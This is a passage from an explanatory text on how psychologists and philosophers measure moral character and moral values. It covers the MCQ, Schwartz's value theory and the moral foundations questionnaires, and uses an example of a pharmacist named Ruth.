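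These results are good evidence that the two scores are not interchangeable. D's larger number of items does not explain the difference, since ten randomly chosen D items gave similar results. However, D had an advantage because its items came from other dark trait questionnaires, which resemble the ones it was predicting. People who are willing to agree with one nasty statement about themselves may be willing to agree with others, and D could partly measure this willingness.

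The distinction between D and Honesty-Humility was less clear in a task with real money than in questionnaires. In the second study, 313 people divided points between themselves and a stranger, and some options let them reduce the stranger's payment at a cost to themselves. Horsten and colleagues expected D to predict these spiteful choices better than low Honesty-Humility, but the correlations (.13 for D and .19 for low Honesty-Humility) did not differ reliably. Together, the two traits explained only about 4% of the variation in these choices.

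The dispute affects how broad a general moral factor would have to be. In the HEXACO model, Honesty-Humility is independent of Emotionality, the factor that includes empathy. But D includes a lack of empathy, and it also correlates with HEXACO Agreeableness (−.45) and Conscientiousness (−.32). So whether honesty and compassion appear related depends partly on what researchers include in each scale. Both sides still agree that dark traits overlap a great deal.

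### The unity of the virtues

Philosophers asked whether the virtues go together long before psychologists tried to measure them. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that the virtues are in some sense one thing, a kind of knowledge. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the virtues are distinct but that nobody can fully have one without the others, because each requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do, and practical wisdom requires all of them.

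Honesty shows why someone might believe this. A fully honest person has to judge when the truth is needed, how to say it and when silence would mislead, and these judgements are hard to make well without caring about the people involved. On this view, Ruth's honesty is at best incomplete. She sees what honesty requires when she makes a dispensing error, but she judges poorly what she owes her colleagues.

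Aristotle's thesis concerns what it takes to have a virtue fully, while factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. The thesis could therefore be true without a common factor, or false with one. If nobody is fully virtuous, full honesty could require fairness even though the two traits do not correlate at all among ordinary people. The traits could also correlate perfectly in a population where even the most honest and fair person often lies and cheats, and this would not show that full honesty requires fairness.

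Aristotle accepted that natural tendencies to be brave or just can occur separately. Questionnaires probably measure something closer to these tendencies than to full virtue, so someone who scores high on honesty and low on fairness does not disprove his view. The view is also hard to test, because a defender can always say that an unfair person's honesty was never complete.

Honesty, kindness and loyalty may or may not share something that makes them all moral. Sun and Schwitzgebel hold that measuring overall moral goodness requires this kind of unity, and they consider the requirement a major difficulty for any measure. They cite research by Lawrence Walker and colleagues that found several types of moral personality, such as brave, caring and deliberative, instead of one ideal. If there are several good ways to be a moral person, two equally admirable people could have quite different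 scores on the same traits.

### A total without a common factor

Even if moral traits proved uncorrelated, a moral character score could still exist as a formative construct, which summarises its parts without causing them. A decathlon score, for example, summarises an athlete's performance in ten events. It could be calculated even if sprinters were no better than anyone else at throwing the discus, because it does not depend on one ability underlying all ten events.

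The same holds for six uncorrelated moral traits. Their loadings on a general factor would be zero, and so would omega hierarchical. But people would still differ in their total scores, and someone high on all six traits would score above someone low on all six. Each trait would correlate at about .41 (1/√6) with the total only because the total includes that trait.

Such a total could also be reliable. If the measure of each trait had a reliability of .80, error would make up a fifth of the total's variance, so the total would also have a reliability of .80. A low omega hierarchical therefore means that a score does not mainly reflect one common factor, not that the score is mostly error.

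The total could not support inferences from one trait to another. It also would not explain Ruth's honesty, because her honesty would be part of it. The choice of weights would matter more than it does when traits share a strong common factor, because people's ranking then usually stays much the same whatever the weights.

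## Scoring a person's overall moral character

Scoring moral character as a total requires deciding which traits to include and how much each one counts. Sun and Schwitzgebel call a measure fixed if the researcher sets these criteria beforehand, and flexible if the rater decides what counts as moral.

The simplest flexible measure is a single question, such as "How moral is Ruth?", answered from 0 to 100. Raters may have different parts of her conduct in mind, and nobody could tell this from the numbers. A fixed measure might average ratings of compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty, or combine records of meat-eating, charitable giving and environmental behaviour. It scores everyone by the same rule, even people who reject the rule, so someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat would still lose points for it under the second measure.

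### The Moral Character Questionnaire

The Moral Character Questionnaire, which Michael Furr and colleagues published in 2022, combines the two approaches. Respondents rate their agreement with 30 statements from 1 to 5. Six statements, such as "I am not a particularly virtuous person", form a general morality scale that names no particular virtue. The other 24 cover honesty, compassion, fairness, loyalty, respect and purity, with four statements each. Respect includes deference to authority and tradition, and purity means self-restraint and avoiding what people consider vulgar or degrading. Researchers who don't want to take a position on what morality includes can use the general scale alone.

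The six domain scales name the virtues, but respondents decide much of what each virtue means. Ruth, for example, could agree with "I am a fair person" while thinking of her time sheets.

Ağbuğa and Ağbuğa (2026), in *Reliability and Validity Study of the Turkish Version of Moral Character Questionnaire*, gave the translated questionnaire to 492 students at a university in western Turkey. Factor analysis produced seven groups of items, which mostly matched the general scale and the six domains. But the loyalty item "I believe it is important not to betray people" grouped with the compassion items, so the researchers removed it, along with a poorly fitting item from the general scale. The seven-part model still fell short of the usual standard for fit. They then removed three more items, one each from fairness, loyalty and purity, and allowed for extra overlap between some similar statements.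 The resulting 25-item model had an acceptable fit.

The loyalty scale kept only two of its four items, and its alpha was .68, slightly below the conventional minimum of .70, largely because the scale is so short. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four items that correlated as strongly as these two would have a reliability of about .81. However, finding four statements about loyalty that Turkish students treat as one subject is difficult.

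The betrayal item may reflect a cultural difference, if Turkish students think of not betraying people as a way of caring for them. But Ağbuğa and Ağbuğa had no comparison group outside Turkey, so they could not test this. Another possible explanation is the wording, because agreeing with four of the five discarded items, such as "I shift my loyalties easily", indicates worse character, and respondents often misread such items. The researchers also revised the model and tested the revision on the same students' answers, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

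The Turkish results allow a rough comparison between a flexible and a fixed score for the same people. The general scale correlated between .35 and .41 with each of the six domains. The domains correlated between .34 and .53 with one another, so the general scale would correlate about .52 with an equally weighted total of all six. If scores are normally distributed, a student in the top half on the general scale would have about a two in three chance of being in the top half on the total. Measurement error explains only part of the difference between the two scores, so the students were probably not just averaging these six virtues when they rated their own morality in general.

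Versions from other countries differ more. According to Ağbuğa and Ağbuğa, an Indonesian adaptation by Jannah and Lusiria (2025) produced three factors instead of seven. Yu and Xie started from Confucian culture instead of translating an American list. They consulted experts, held focus groups with 39 Chinese students, and tested the resulting Chinese Moral Character Questionnaire on 565 students in Hong Kong. Its 46 items cover goodness, truthfulness, decency, wisdom, loyalty, dependability and filial piety (duty towards one's parents). Someone who moves home to look after elderly parents would clearly get credit for it on the Chinese questionnaire, but on the American one only if they thought of it as loyalty or compassion.

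### Choosing traits by what they predict

Researchers can also choose which traits to include in a moral character score by finding out which ones predict good and bad behaviour. Cohen, Panter and colleagues (2014), in *Moral Character in the Workplace*, did this with more than two dozen existing measures. They did not expect moral character to be a single dimension, and their practical aim was to tell employers which traits are most worth measuring.

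Two of their studies followed American employees for three months, 1,020 people in one and 494 in the other. The researchers measured 22 individual differences and asked how often the employees did harmful things at work, such as being rude to customers or taking supplies home. They also asked about helpful things, such as mentoring colleagues or listening to someone's problems, and 341 coworkers reported on the employees' behaviour. A separate survey covered conduct outside these workplaces.

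The employees with high moral character tended to have high levels of Honesty-Humility, empathic concern and guilt proneness. They were also more conscientious and self-controlled, thought more about future consequences, and cared more about being moral. These findings fit the motivational, ability and identity elements that Cohen and Morse had proposed.

Level of moral reasoning (in the tradition of Kohlberg), Emotionality and social value orientation revealed little about character. Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers usually study moral reasoning with dilemmas that have no clear answer, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Taking office supplies is not such a dilemma, because most people know it is wrong. The result for social value orientation is more surprising, because caring about others' outcomes when dividing resources sounds like a form of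 generosity.

Employees with low moral character did more harmful things and fewer helpful ones, according to their own reports and their coworkers'. Cohen and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and whether the employer enforced an ethics code, and report that traits still had consistent effects. In the survey, adults with low moral character reported more delinquent behaviour and were more tolerant of unethical negotiating tactics. The coworkers' reports are the strongest part of this evidence, because they do not come from the person who filled in the trait questionnaires. But there were only 341 coworkers for 1,514 employees, so most employees had no coworker report.

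Choosing traits by what they predict has a clear advantage over listing every quality people admire. For example, the VIA inventory includes creativity, but Cohen and colleagues do not count it as a moral trait because other research has linked it to cheating.

Predicting behaviour doesn't show what morality is, however, because researchers must first decide which behaviours are good and bad. Cohen and colleagues checked their choice with more than 400 working adults, who agreed that the harmful behaviours were immoral and the helpful ones moral. But one of the helpful behaviours was changing shifts to accommodate coworkers, and Ruth could get credit for doing this for two friends at everyone else's expense. One of the harmful behaviours was leaving work early, which may matter more to an employer than to a moral philosopher. Conscientiousness may look so important to moral character in these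 studies partly because conscientious people leave early less often.

### Moral reputation and happiness

In *Are moral people happier?*, Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025) scored moral character with a fixed composite of compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability. They asked Americans to rate the moral relevance of many traits and chose these six because they were rated highest, as Sun explains in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*. They then asked other people to rate each participant on the six traits, because they doubted that participants would describe their own morality candidly.

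In two samples of American students (221 and 286 people), the raters were friends, relatives and romantic partners. In China, 711 employees who worked in small teams rated one another confidentially. To get more people from the extremes in the third study, the researchers asked Americans to nominate two of the most moral people they knew, two of the least moral and two in between. The 281 nominees who took part reported their own well-being and named acquaintances who also rated their character.

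People with better moral reputations generally reported more happiness and more meaning in life. Among students, moral reputation was generally associated with meaning, but it was associated with happiness in only one of the two samples. The associations mostly remained when Sun and colleagues controlled for religiosity, other demographic differences and how much the raters liked the person.

They also found no significant difference in how strongly kindness and integrity were related to well-being, so the weight a composite gives to each probably matters little in studies of well-being. The results do not show that becoming more moral would make anyone happier. As Sun acknowledges in Psyche, unhappy people may be too preoccupied with their own distress to think much about others. Happy people might also make a better impression, and their reputations would then exaggerate their virtues.

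### What a general score would have to get right

Having a reputation for widely accepted virtues is different from being a good person overall. Sun and Schwitzgebel set out four conceptual requirements for measuring overall moral goodness. There must be general facts about how moral a person is, and the measure must identify the right characteristics, weight them correctly, and mean the same thing when applied to different people. The table divides these requirements into parts and gives Sun and Schwitzgebel's assessment of each.

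| Requirement | Flexible measure | Fixed measure |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what is moral | Probably met | Probably met |
| The same general things are moral for everyone | Significant difficulty | Major difficulty |
| What is moral does not depend on fine details of a situation | Significant difficulty | Major difficulty |
| The measure identifies the right characteristics | Major difficulty | Major difficulty |
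| Morality is coherent, and its parts can be weighed in a common currency | Major difficulty | Major difficulty |
| Users can tell what the score covers | Major difficulty | Probably met |
| All raters use the same criteria | Major difficulty | Not applicable |
| The score covers the same thoughts, feelings or behaviour in everyone | Not applicable | Probably met |
| These have the same moral significance for everyone | Not applicable | Major difficulty |
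| The score fits what people themselves regard as moral | Significant difficulty | Major difficulty |

Some philosophers deny that there are general moral facts. Moral sceptics think there are no moral facts at all. Relativists think that what is moral differs between groups, and particularists think it depends on details of each situation that no rule can fully specify. If the most extreme forms of these views were true, no measure of overall moral goodness could work. Sun and Schwitzgebel assume that these extreme forms are false, since genocide, for example, deserves condemnation everywhere.

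They take the moderate forms more seriously. The age of sexual consent is 16 in Cuba and 18 in Turkey, and there may be no fact about which is correct. Groups may also reasonably differ in how much they expect people to share with neighbours and relatives. A fixed measure of generosity would apply one standard to all of them. A flexible rating could avoid this problem, but only if the rater knows the local standards.

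Even a sceptic who thinks nobody is really moral or immoral could use a moral character score to describe how well someone meets a standard that the researcher has stated.

### Which characteristics count

The standard for what counts as moral could come from the individual rater, common opinion or an ethical theory. Relying on individual raters means accepting whatever unusual or mistaken views they hold. Sun and colleagues relied on common opinion to select the traits for their composite.

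Common opinion can be wrong, as it once was about slavery. Sun and Schwitzgebel suggest that it may still be unreliable today, partly because human cooperation evolved in small communities, where it was arguably useful to favour relatives and the near future. People also tend to blame someone less for letting harm happen than for causing it. Philosophers who think these tendencies are errors would expect a score based on common opinion to repeat them.

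Researchers could use an ethical theory to correct such errors, but they would have to choose one and defend it. Suppose they choose utilitarianism, the view that people should promote everyone's welfare impartially. A man who is unpleasant to everyone around him but saves two lives a year by giving away a tenth of his income would then score higher than a man who is devoted to his family but gives nothing. Many people would find this ranking absurd, and many philosophers would reject it. Researchers who adopt a theory take a side in a dispute that specialists have not resolved.

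### How much each trait counts

Even people who agree on which traits are virtues may disagree about how to weigh them. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether someone who is stingy but fair is more moral than someone who is generous but plays favourites. There may be no correct answer, because generosity and fairness may have no common unit.

Utilitarianism could in principle score a person's overall moral character by adding up the pleasure and pain their acts produce, but nobody can trace all the consequences. In the television comedy *The Good Place*, a man loses moral points for giving his grandmother roses, because exploited workers picked them and the profits went to a racist billionaire.

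Sun and Schwitzgebel hold that rough comparisons of people's overall moral character are often possible but precise ones are not. Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, even if Stalin had some virtues and King some vices. A score that could only separate people this different would be of little use, though, because most decisions about people involve candidates who are much more alike.

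An invented example shows how weights can decide a closer comparison. Two people, A and B, have the following scores on a five-point scale.

| | Compassion | Fairness | Respect | Purity | Average of all four | Average of compassion and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 5.0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

B is the better person if all four traits count equally, but A is if only compassion and fairness count. This difference doesn't come from measurement error. Sun and Schwitzgebel describe a similar case in which two judges know the same things about two people but rank them in opposite orders, because one judge cares only about compassion and fairness. With a flexible measure, researchers would see that the judges disagree but might not know why.

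If compassion and fairness together get a share w of the total weight, respect and purity get the rest, and each pair's share is split equally, A scores 5w + 1.5(1 − w) and B scores 3w + 5(1 − w). The scores are equal when w is 7/11, or about 64%, and A scores higher when w is above that. Two people who think compassion and fairness deserve 60% and 70% of the weight, respectively, hold quite similar views, but they would disagree about whether A or B is more moral.

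Even with equal weights, the researcher still influences the result by choosing how to divide up the list. Suppose the researcher replaces compassion with separate scales for kindness, sympathy and helpfulness, and A scores 5 on each while B scores 3. With all six scales weighted equally, A leads with an average of 3.83 to B's 3.67.

Such reversals can happen only if each person scores higher than the other on at least one trait, and they are rarer when the traits are correlated. If the traits were uncorrelated and their scores normally distributed, the average of all four traits and the average of just compassion and fairness would rank 25% of randomly chosen pairs of people in opposite orders. In the Turkish sample, the correlations among the four traits ranged from .35 to .53, which would reduce the figure to about 15%.

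The Cognitive Science Society's *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?* describes five studies by Justin Landy and Alexander Perry on how people weigh traits when they judge someone's character. Participants considered honesty, helpfulness, compassion, loyalty and responsibility most important, but their overall judgements came close to a simple average of everything they knew about the person. They also didn't think a person could have too much of a virtue, although Aristotle would have expected them to. These results give researchers a reason to use equal weights if they want to predict how people judge character, but they don't show that people judge it correctly.

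### Whether a score means the same for everyone

Psychologists can use a score to compare groups only if it has the same meaning in each group. They can test part of this statistically by checking for measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. To check this for the Moral Character Questionnaire, researchers would need to analyse Turkish and American answers together, because similar results from separate studies are not enough to show invariance.

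Even with measurement invariance, the trait might not have the same moral importance in both groups. If only one group regards sexual purity or religious observance as central to being good, the same list of virtues would describe one group's moral character more fully than the other's.

With flexible measures, researchers usually don't know which standards the raters used. They can ask raters to explain their answers, but raters may be unaware of influences such as stereotypes.

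Researchers also have to consider whether the people they study would recognise the score as a moral one. By a strict utilitarian standard, it is selfish to keep both your kidneys when a stranger needs one. A score based on this standard might be philosophically defensible but have little connection with what makes people feel guilty or admire each other. Compassionate, honest and fair people tend to be liked and respected, whereas people who make utilitarian decisions seem to suffer socially for them. A researcher who wants to understand how morality affects people's lives may therefore prefer a score based on common opinion, even if that opinion is partly wrong.

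### The case for broad scores

Psychologists ask some broad questions, such as whether studying ethics or meditating makes people better, and whether society is making moral progress. Measuring only one trait could give a misleading answer. If a course made students more honest but less kind, researchers who measured only honesty would count the course as a success.

Broad scores are also more useful for groups than for individuals, because random errors partly cancel out in a group average. The choice of weights may matter less too. Given the Turkish correlations, the average of all four traits would correlate at about .90 with the average of compassion and fairness, so a study of whether moral people are happier would probably reach much the same conclusion with either.

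Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure, getting what you want, or having things that are objectively good, such as close relationships, but self-report questionnaires based on these theories give similar results. This is somewhat encouraging for the measurement of moral character, though whether different moral character scores agree as well is an empirical question. The estimate of .52 for the flexible and fixed scores of the Turkish students is not very promising, but it comes from one sample.

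Sun and Schwitzgebel do not reject broad scores entirely, but they recommend that researchers state what a score contains. A researcher might, for example, report a score for "commonsense morality", measured as an equally weighted set of virtues that North Americans typically consider moral. This avoids having to defend the score as a true measure of a person's goodness. But readers may ignore the qualification, especially when they read a headline that moral people are happier. Sun, whose own research depends on such measures, is considerably more optimistic than Schwitzgebel about measuring broad moral traits.

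### Using scores on individuals

Employers, admissions committees and voters want to know who is trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues present their research as useful for hiring and promotion, and conclude that "moral people can be identified by self-reports in surveys". In an essay published the same year, Cohen and Morse advised organisations to avoid people with low moral character.

Sun and Schwitzgebel think this kind of use is rarely justified. They expect any practical measure to have at best a small to medium correlation with how moral people actually are. If the correlation were .30 and both followed bell curves, about 40% of the applicants an employer rejected for scoring in the bottom half would actually belong in the top half. The error rate could be higher in practice, because applicants exaggerate their virtues to different degrees.

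One could object that people already judge one another's character, often badly and with racial or other stereotypes, so even a mediocre test might be an improvement. Sun and Schwitzgebel give two replies. A test that seems scientific could make employers overconfident, and so less willing to look for other evidence. And if every employer uses the same test, the same people will be rejected every time, whereas an applicant misjudged by one interviewer may be judged fairly by the next. The second reply seems stronger, because employers could learn to be more modest about a test's accuracy, but this would not help an applicant whom every employer rejects for the same reason.

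Apart from any errors, a test of overall moral character would give low scores to people who reasonably disagree with its designers about morality, even if they had done nothing wrong. Once a score affects people's prospects, they will try to raise it without behaving any better. Publishing the scoring rules makes this easier, but keeping them secret prevents people from challenging their results.

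Narrower judgements are easier to defend. Courts and parole boards sometimes use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a rating scale. Even its creator, Robert Hare, has worried about its misuse by people without the training or integrity to apply it fairly. But researchers can at least compare a claim that a prisoner is likely to reoffend with what released prisoners go on to do, whereas they have no comparable way to check a claim that he is a bad person overall.

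Even a perfectly accurate score would raise ethical questions. Excluding someone from a job because of their character, before they have done anything wrong, resembles punishing them in advance. People might also reasonably regard their moral character as private and object to anyone measuring it without their consent.

Sun and Schwitzgebel allow for possible exceptions, such as using an imperfect score as one consideration among many in assessing a candidate for political office, where a bad choice can harm many people. They also think it would be strange to tell people never to act on their impressions of someone's character. Ruth's night staff, for example, do not need a validated questionnaire to decide whether to trust her with next month's rota.

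## Measuring moral values and their link to conduct

Ruth holds honesty as a moral value, but so do most people, along with kindness, fairness and much else. We therefore learn little about someone from a list of the principles they approve of, and more from which ones they put first when they cannot satisfy them all.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz made conflicts between values central to his theory. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten basic values from what all people need to survive as individuals, coordinate with others and keep their groups going.

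| Value | Goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting or harming others or breaking social norms | Conservation |
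| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

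The values form a circle, so self-direction at the bottom of the table is next to universalism at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, someone who seeks personal success will often also gain authority over others. Values on opposite sides conflict, because time spent on one's own success cannot be spent helping others.

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they like. A later version of the theory, with 19 values, divides benevolence into being dependable and being caring, and separates a commitment to equality and justice from tolerance and from protecting nature.

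Samples from 67 nations support the circular arrangement. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought were missing from the survey, but found no further basic value. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites findings from 82 countries. Individuals differed substantially in their priorities, but average priorities followed a similar order in most societies.

Only some of Schwartz's ten values are moral values. Benevolence and universalism are the clearest cases because they concern other people's welfare. In Schwartz's original survey, honesty comes under benevolence and equality under universalism. Conformity and tradition are harder to classify. Conformity includes not harming others, but also obeying norms that may have little to do with morality. A religious person may regard tradition as a serious moral obligation. Few people would call excitement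 or wealth a moral goal. Respondents rate how important each goal is in their lives, not whether they regard it as moral, so the researcher has to decide which scores to treat as measures of moral values.

Moral values can also conflict with each other, even when they are adjacent on the circle. Ruth's rota might express benevolence, since she is looking after people close to her. It conflicts with universalism, which would require her to give the night staff's weekends the same weight.

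### Why researchers centre the scores

In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 short items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes people by what matters to them, such as being rich or having new ideas, and respondents say how similar they are to each person. Schwartz developed it partly for children and people who are not used to abstract questions.

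Many of the individual scores are imprecise. Schwartz reports an average alpha of .61 for the ten values in the original survey and .57 in the 21-item version of the portraits that the European Social Survey uses. A newer 57-item version reaches .77.

Respondents also use rating scales differently. Some rate almost everything as very important, while others rarely go above the middle of the scale. Researchers usually correct for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings.

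| | Care | Each of the other three | Average of all four | Care, centred | Each of the others, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

X's raw score for care is higher, but Y gives care more priority. If care conflicted with another value, Y would have a clearer reason than X to choose care, because X considers the alternatives nearly as important. Schwartz recommends using priorities because most actions serve some values at the expense of others.

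Centring removes real differences as well as differences in answering style. X may hold all four values more strongly than Y, but each person's centred scores add up to zero, so nobody can score high on all four. If all the values on the list are moral, the centred scores show which moral value a person puts first, but not how much they care about morality.

Centring also does not correct for how widely people spread their answers. Y's ratings differ by two points and X's by one. If Y simply prefers more extreme answers, the centred scores exaggerate how much more Y prioritises care than X does. Dividing each centred score by the standard deviation of the person's four ratings would give X and Y the same score for care, 1.73, but it would do so even if Y really does distinguish more sharply between care and the rest.

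Centring also makes values look slightly more opposed than they are. Suppose there are k values, each with variance v after centring, and each pair has covariance c. Since everyone's centred scores add up to zero, the variance of the sum is zero:

kv + k(k − 1)c = 0

With k values, the correlation between any two is −1/(k − 1), even if the raw ratings were unrelated. This is −.33 with four values and −.11 with ten, so a weak negative correlation between two of Schwartz's values is not evidence that they conflict.

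### Priorities in a cooperation game

A study of 90 students in Israel suggests that value priorities matter for behaviour. Each student divided money with an anonymous member of their group. In the cooperative option, the student kept slightly less than they could have so that the other person received as much as possible. Schwartz expected students who valued benevolence to be more likely to choose this option, and those who valued power to be less likely.

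Centred benevolence scores correlated at .38 with cooperation and power scores at −.37, with the other values in between. Schwartz then divided the students at the median on both values. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups. So students who valued benevolence highly were not especially cooperative if they also valued power highly. The percentages are rough because the groups averaged fewer than 23 students, but measuring benevolence alone would not have revealed this pattern.

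The study does not show that the students' values caused their choices. People also adapt their values to their circumstances, for example by coming to value independence more when their job allows it. Experiments by Verplanken and Holland (2002) provide better evidence of causation, because making certain values more prominent in people's minds affected their behaviour.

### The moral foundations questionnaires

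Schwartz's questionnaires cover goals from pleasure to national security, whereas the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011, covers only moral concerns. It is based on moral foundations theory, according to which cultures build their moralities on a few widely shared intuitions, called foundations. The original version measures five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the theory, care and fairness are individualising foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three are binding foundations because they hold groups together.

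The questionnaire has 30 items in two formats. In one half, respondents rate how relevant something is when they decide whether an act is right or wrong, for example whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they rate their agreement with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity.

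Critics objected that the fairness scale combined two principles. Some people think fairness means equal shares, and others think it means rewards in proportion to effort or merit. A manager could give every pharmacist the same number of free weekends, or give more to those who work the most night shifts, and defend either rota as fair. Ruth's rota satisfies neither principle, because her friends get the free weekends without working the nights.

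*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MFQ-2, a revised questionnaire based on data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that psychologists study most.) The MFQ-2 replaces fairness with separate scales for equality and proportionality. The researchers wrote 116 candidate items, reduced them in three rounds with participants from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and chose the final 36 using data from 3,902 people in 19 other countries.

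Equality and proportionality correlated at only .21 on average in those 19 countries, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence for separating them. Two people with the same score on the old fairness scale could have had quite different principles.

The revision also dropped the questions about relevance, which had reduced the reliability of the original scales. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them. Some care items concern feelings, such as being pained when someone ignores another person's needs, or describe the respondent as empathetic. These items suit a theory in which moral judgement comes from quick intuitions, but they make the care scale resemble a measure of compassion as a trait. Someone who believes strongly in helping others but feels little when others suffer might get a score that understates how much they value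 helping.

### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues derived a different list from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do. They see morality as a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Their Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven of these: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. It has no scale for purity or for care in general.

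This list separates some values that the moral foundations combine. If Ruth's friends have often covered for her, the free weekends may be a way of returning the favour. The cooperation questionnaire could show that she values reciprocity more than fair division, while the moral foundations questionnaires have no scale for reciprocity.

In *Mapping Morality with a Compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and van Lissa (2019) compared the two questionnaires in four studies. They reported support for their own seven factors but not for the five moral foundations. Since they developed one of the questionnaires, tests by other researchers would carry more weight.

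### The dispute over the moral foundations

Researchers who score a questionnaire on five scales assume that its items measure five distinct things. They test this with confirmatory factor analysis, which calculates the correlations the items should have if the assumption is true and compares them with the actual ones. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least .90, preferably .95.

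Graham and colleagues found that a five-factor model fitted their data better than models with one or two factors, and researchers in several other countries also found that it fitted best among the models they tried. But according to Atari and colleagues, the five-factor model fell substantially short of the conventional thresholds for good fit in all of these studies.

One explanation is that the list of foundations is wrong. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers from 11,496 people in five studies and found that none of the earlier models fitted adequately. Care and fairness each remained a single foundation, but the three binding foundations split into five. Loyalty to one's clan was distinct from loyalty to one's country, and purity was distinct from sanctity. The resulting seven-foundation model fitted well, including in further samples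 from the United States, Australia and China. It also needed a general factor, which may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

Another explanation is the format of the questions. In data from 464,229 people, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (*Measuring Morality*, 2023) found that the model fitted much better once it allowed for the difference between relevance and agreement items. People may answer two relevance questions similarly partly because the questions have the same form. If this is the main problem, the five foundations could be sound even though the questionnaire measures them badly. However, Wormley and colleagues used a bifactor model, so the better fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

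### Comparing values between countries

The theory applies to people everywhere, so researchers have often compared scores between countries. These comparisons require measurement invariance, which has several levels. At the lowest level, the same items belong together in every country. At the next level, each item is as strongly related to its foundation in one country as in another. To compare averages, researchers also need equal intercepts, which means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in.

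Unequal intercepts can look like a difference in values. Suppose people in two countries value purity equally, but those in one country agree more readily that the body is a temple because they know the phrase from sermons. If this raises their average answer to the item by one point, their average on a six-item purity scale will be about 0.17 points higher.

Atari and colleagues cite a test of the questionnaire's 20-item short form with students in 27 countries. The original five-factor model failed in all nine countries where the researchers first tried it. In each country, at least one estimated correlation between two foundations was greater than 1, which is impossible and suggests that the model had too many factors. The researchers adjusted the model and tried it in nine more countries. It ran properly in six, with the following results for 1,906 people.

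| What the model assumes is the same in all six countries | CFI |
|---|---|
| Which items belong to which factor | .870 |
| Also how closely each item is related to its factor | .819 |
| Also the intercepts | .621 |

The last figure means the average scores of these countries were not comparable. The short form and the fixed order of the items may have contributed to the problem. But two other questionnaires did better in the same survey, so the sample alone does not explain the poor results.

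Other researchers disagree. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a 2019 article, tested the same short form in 30 societies and reported that its structure was stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. Atari and colleagues object to dividing the world into these two categories. Pooling Japan and Nigeria as non-WEIRD, for example, could hide differences between them.

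The short form can have problems even within one language. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave 1,496 students a Dutch translation. The five-factor model did not fit, and how closely the items were related to their factors differed between men and women.

The MFQ-2 does better, with a CFI of .979 when the researchers let every item relate to all six foundations. A stricter analysis, which tested the same structure in all 19 countries, gave .896, just below the usual minimum, although two other measures of fit were acceptable. The next table gives the average reliability of each scale and the percentage of intercepts that differed between countries. By convention, it is acceptable for up to 25% of intercepts to differ.

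| Foundation | Average reliability | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | .90 | 5.3% |
| Equality | .89 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | .83 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | .89 | 24.6% |
| Authority | .86 | 16.7% |
| Purity | .82 | 39.5% |

Researchers can therefore compare countries on care with some confidence. Loyalty passed narrowly. Each scale has 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries), and one more difference would have put loyalty over the 25% limit. Purity failed. The item about treating the body as a temple varied the most between countries and was more closely related to authority than to purity. The two items most closely related to purity are about valuing chastity and virginity before marriage, so a high purity score may mainly reflect sexual attitudes.

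Later studies have mostly supported the six scales. *Italian adaptation and psychometric analysis of the moral foundations questionnaire 2* (Frisari, Bonora and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the six factors in a sample of 947 Italian adults. According to TU Dortmund, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) also confirmed them in Ghana, but found only weak support for grouping them into individualising and binding foundations. For now, reporting the six scores separately is safer.

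### Two parts of utilitarianism

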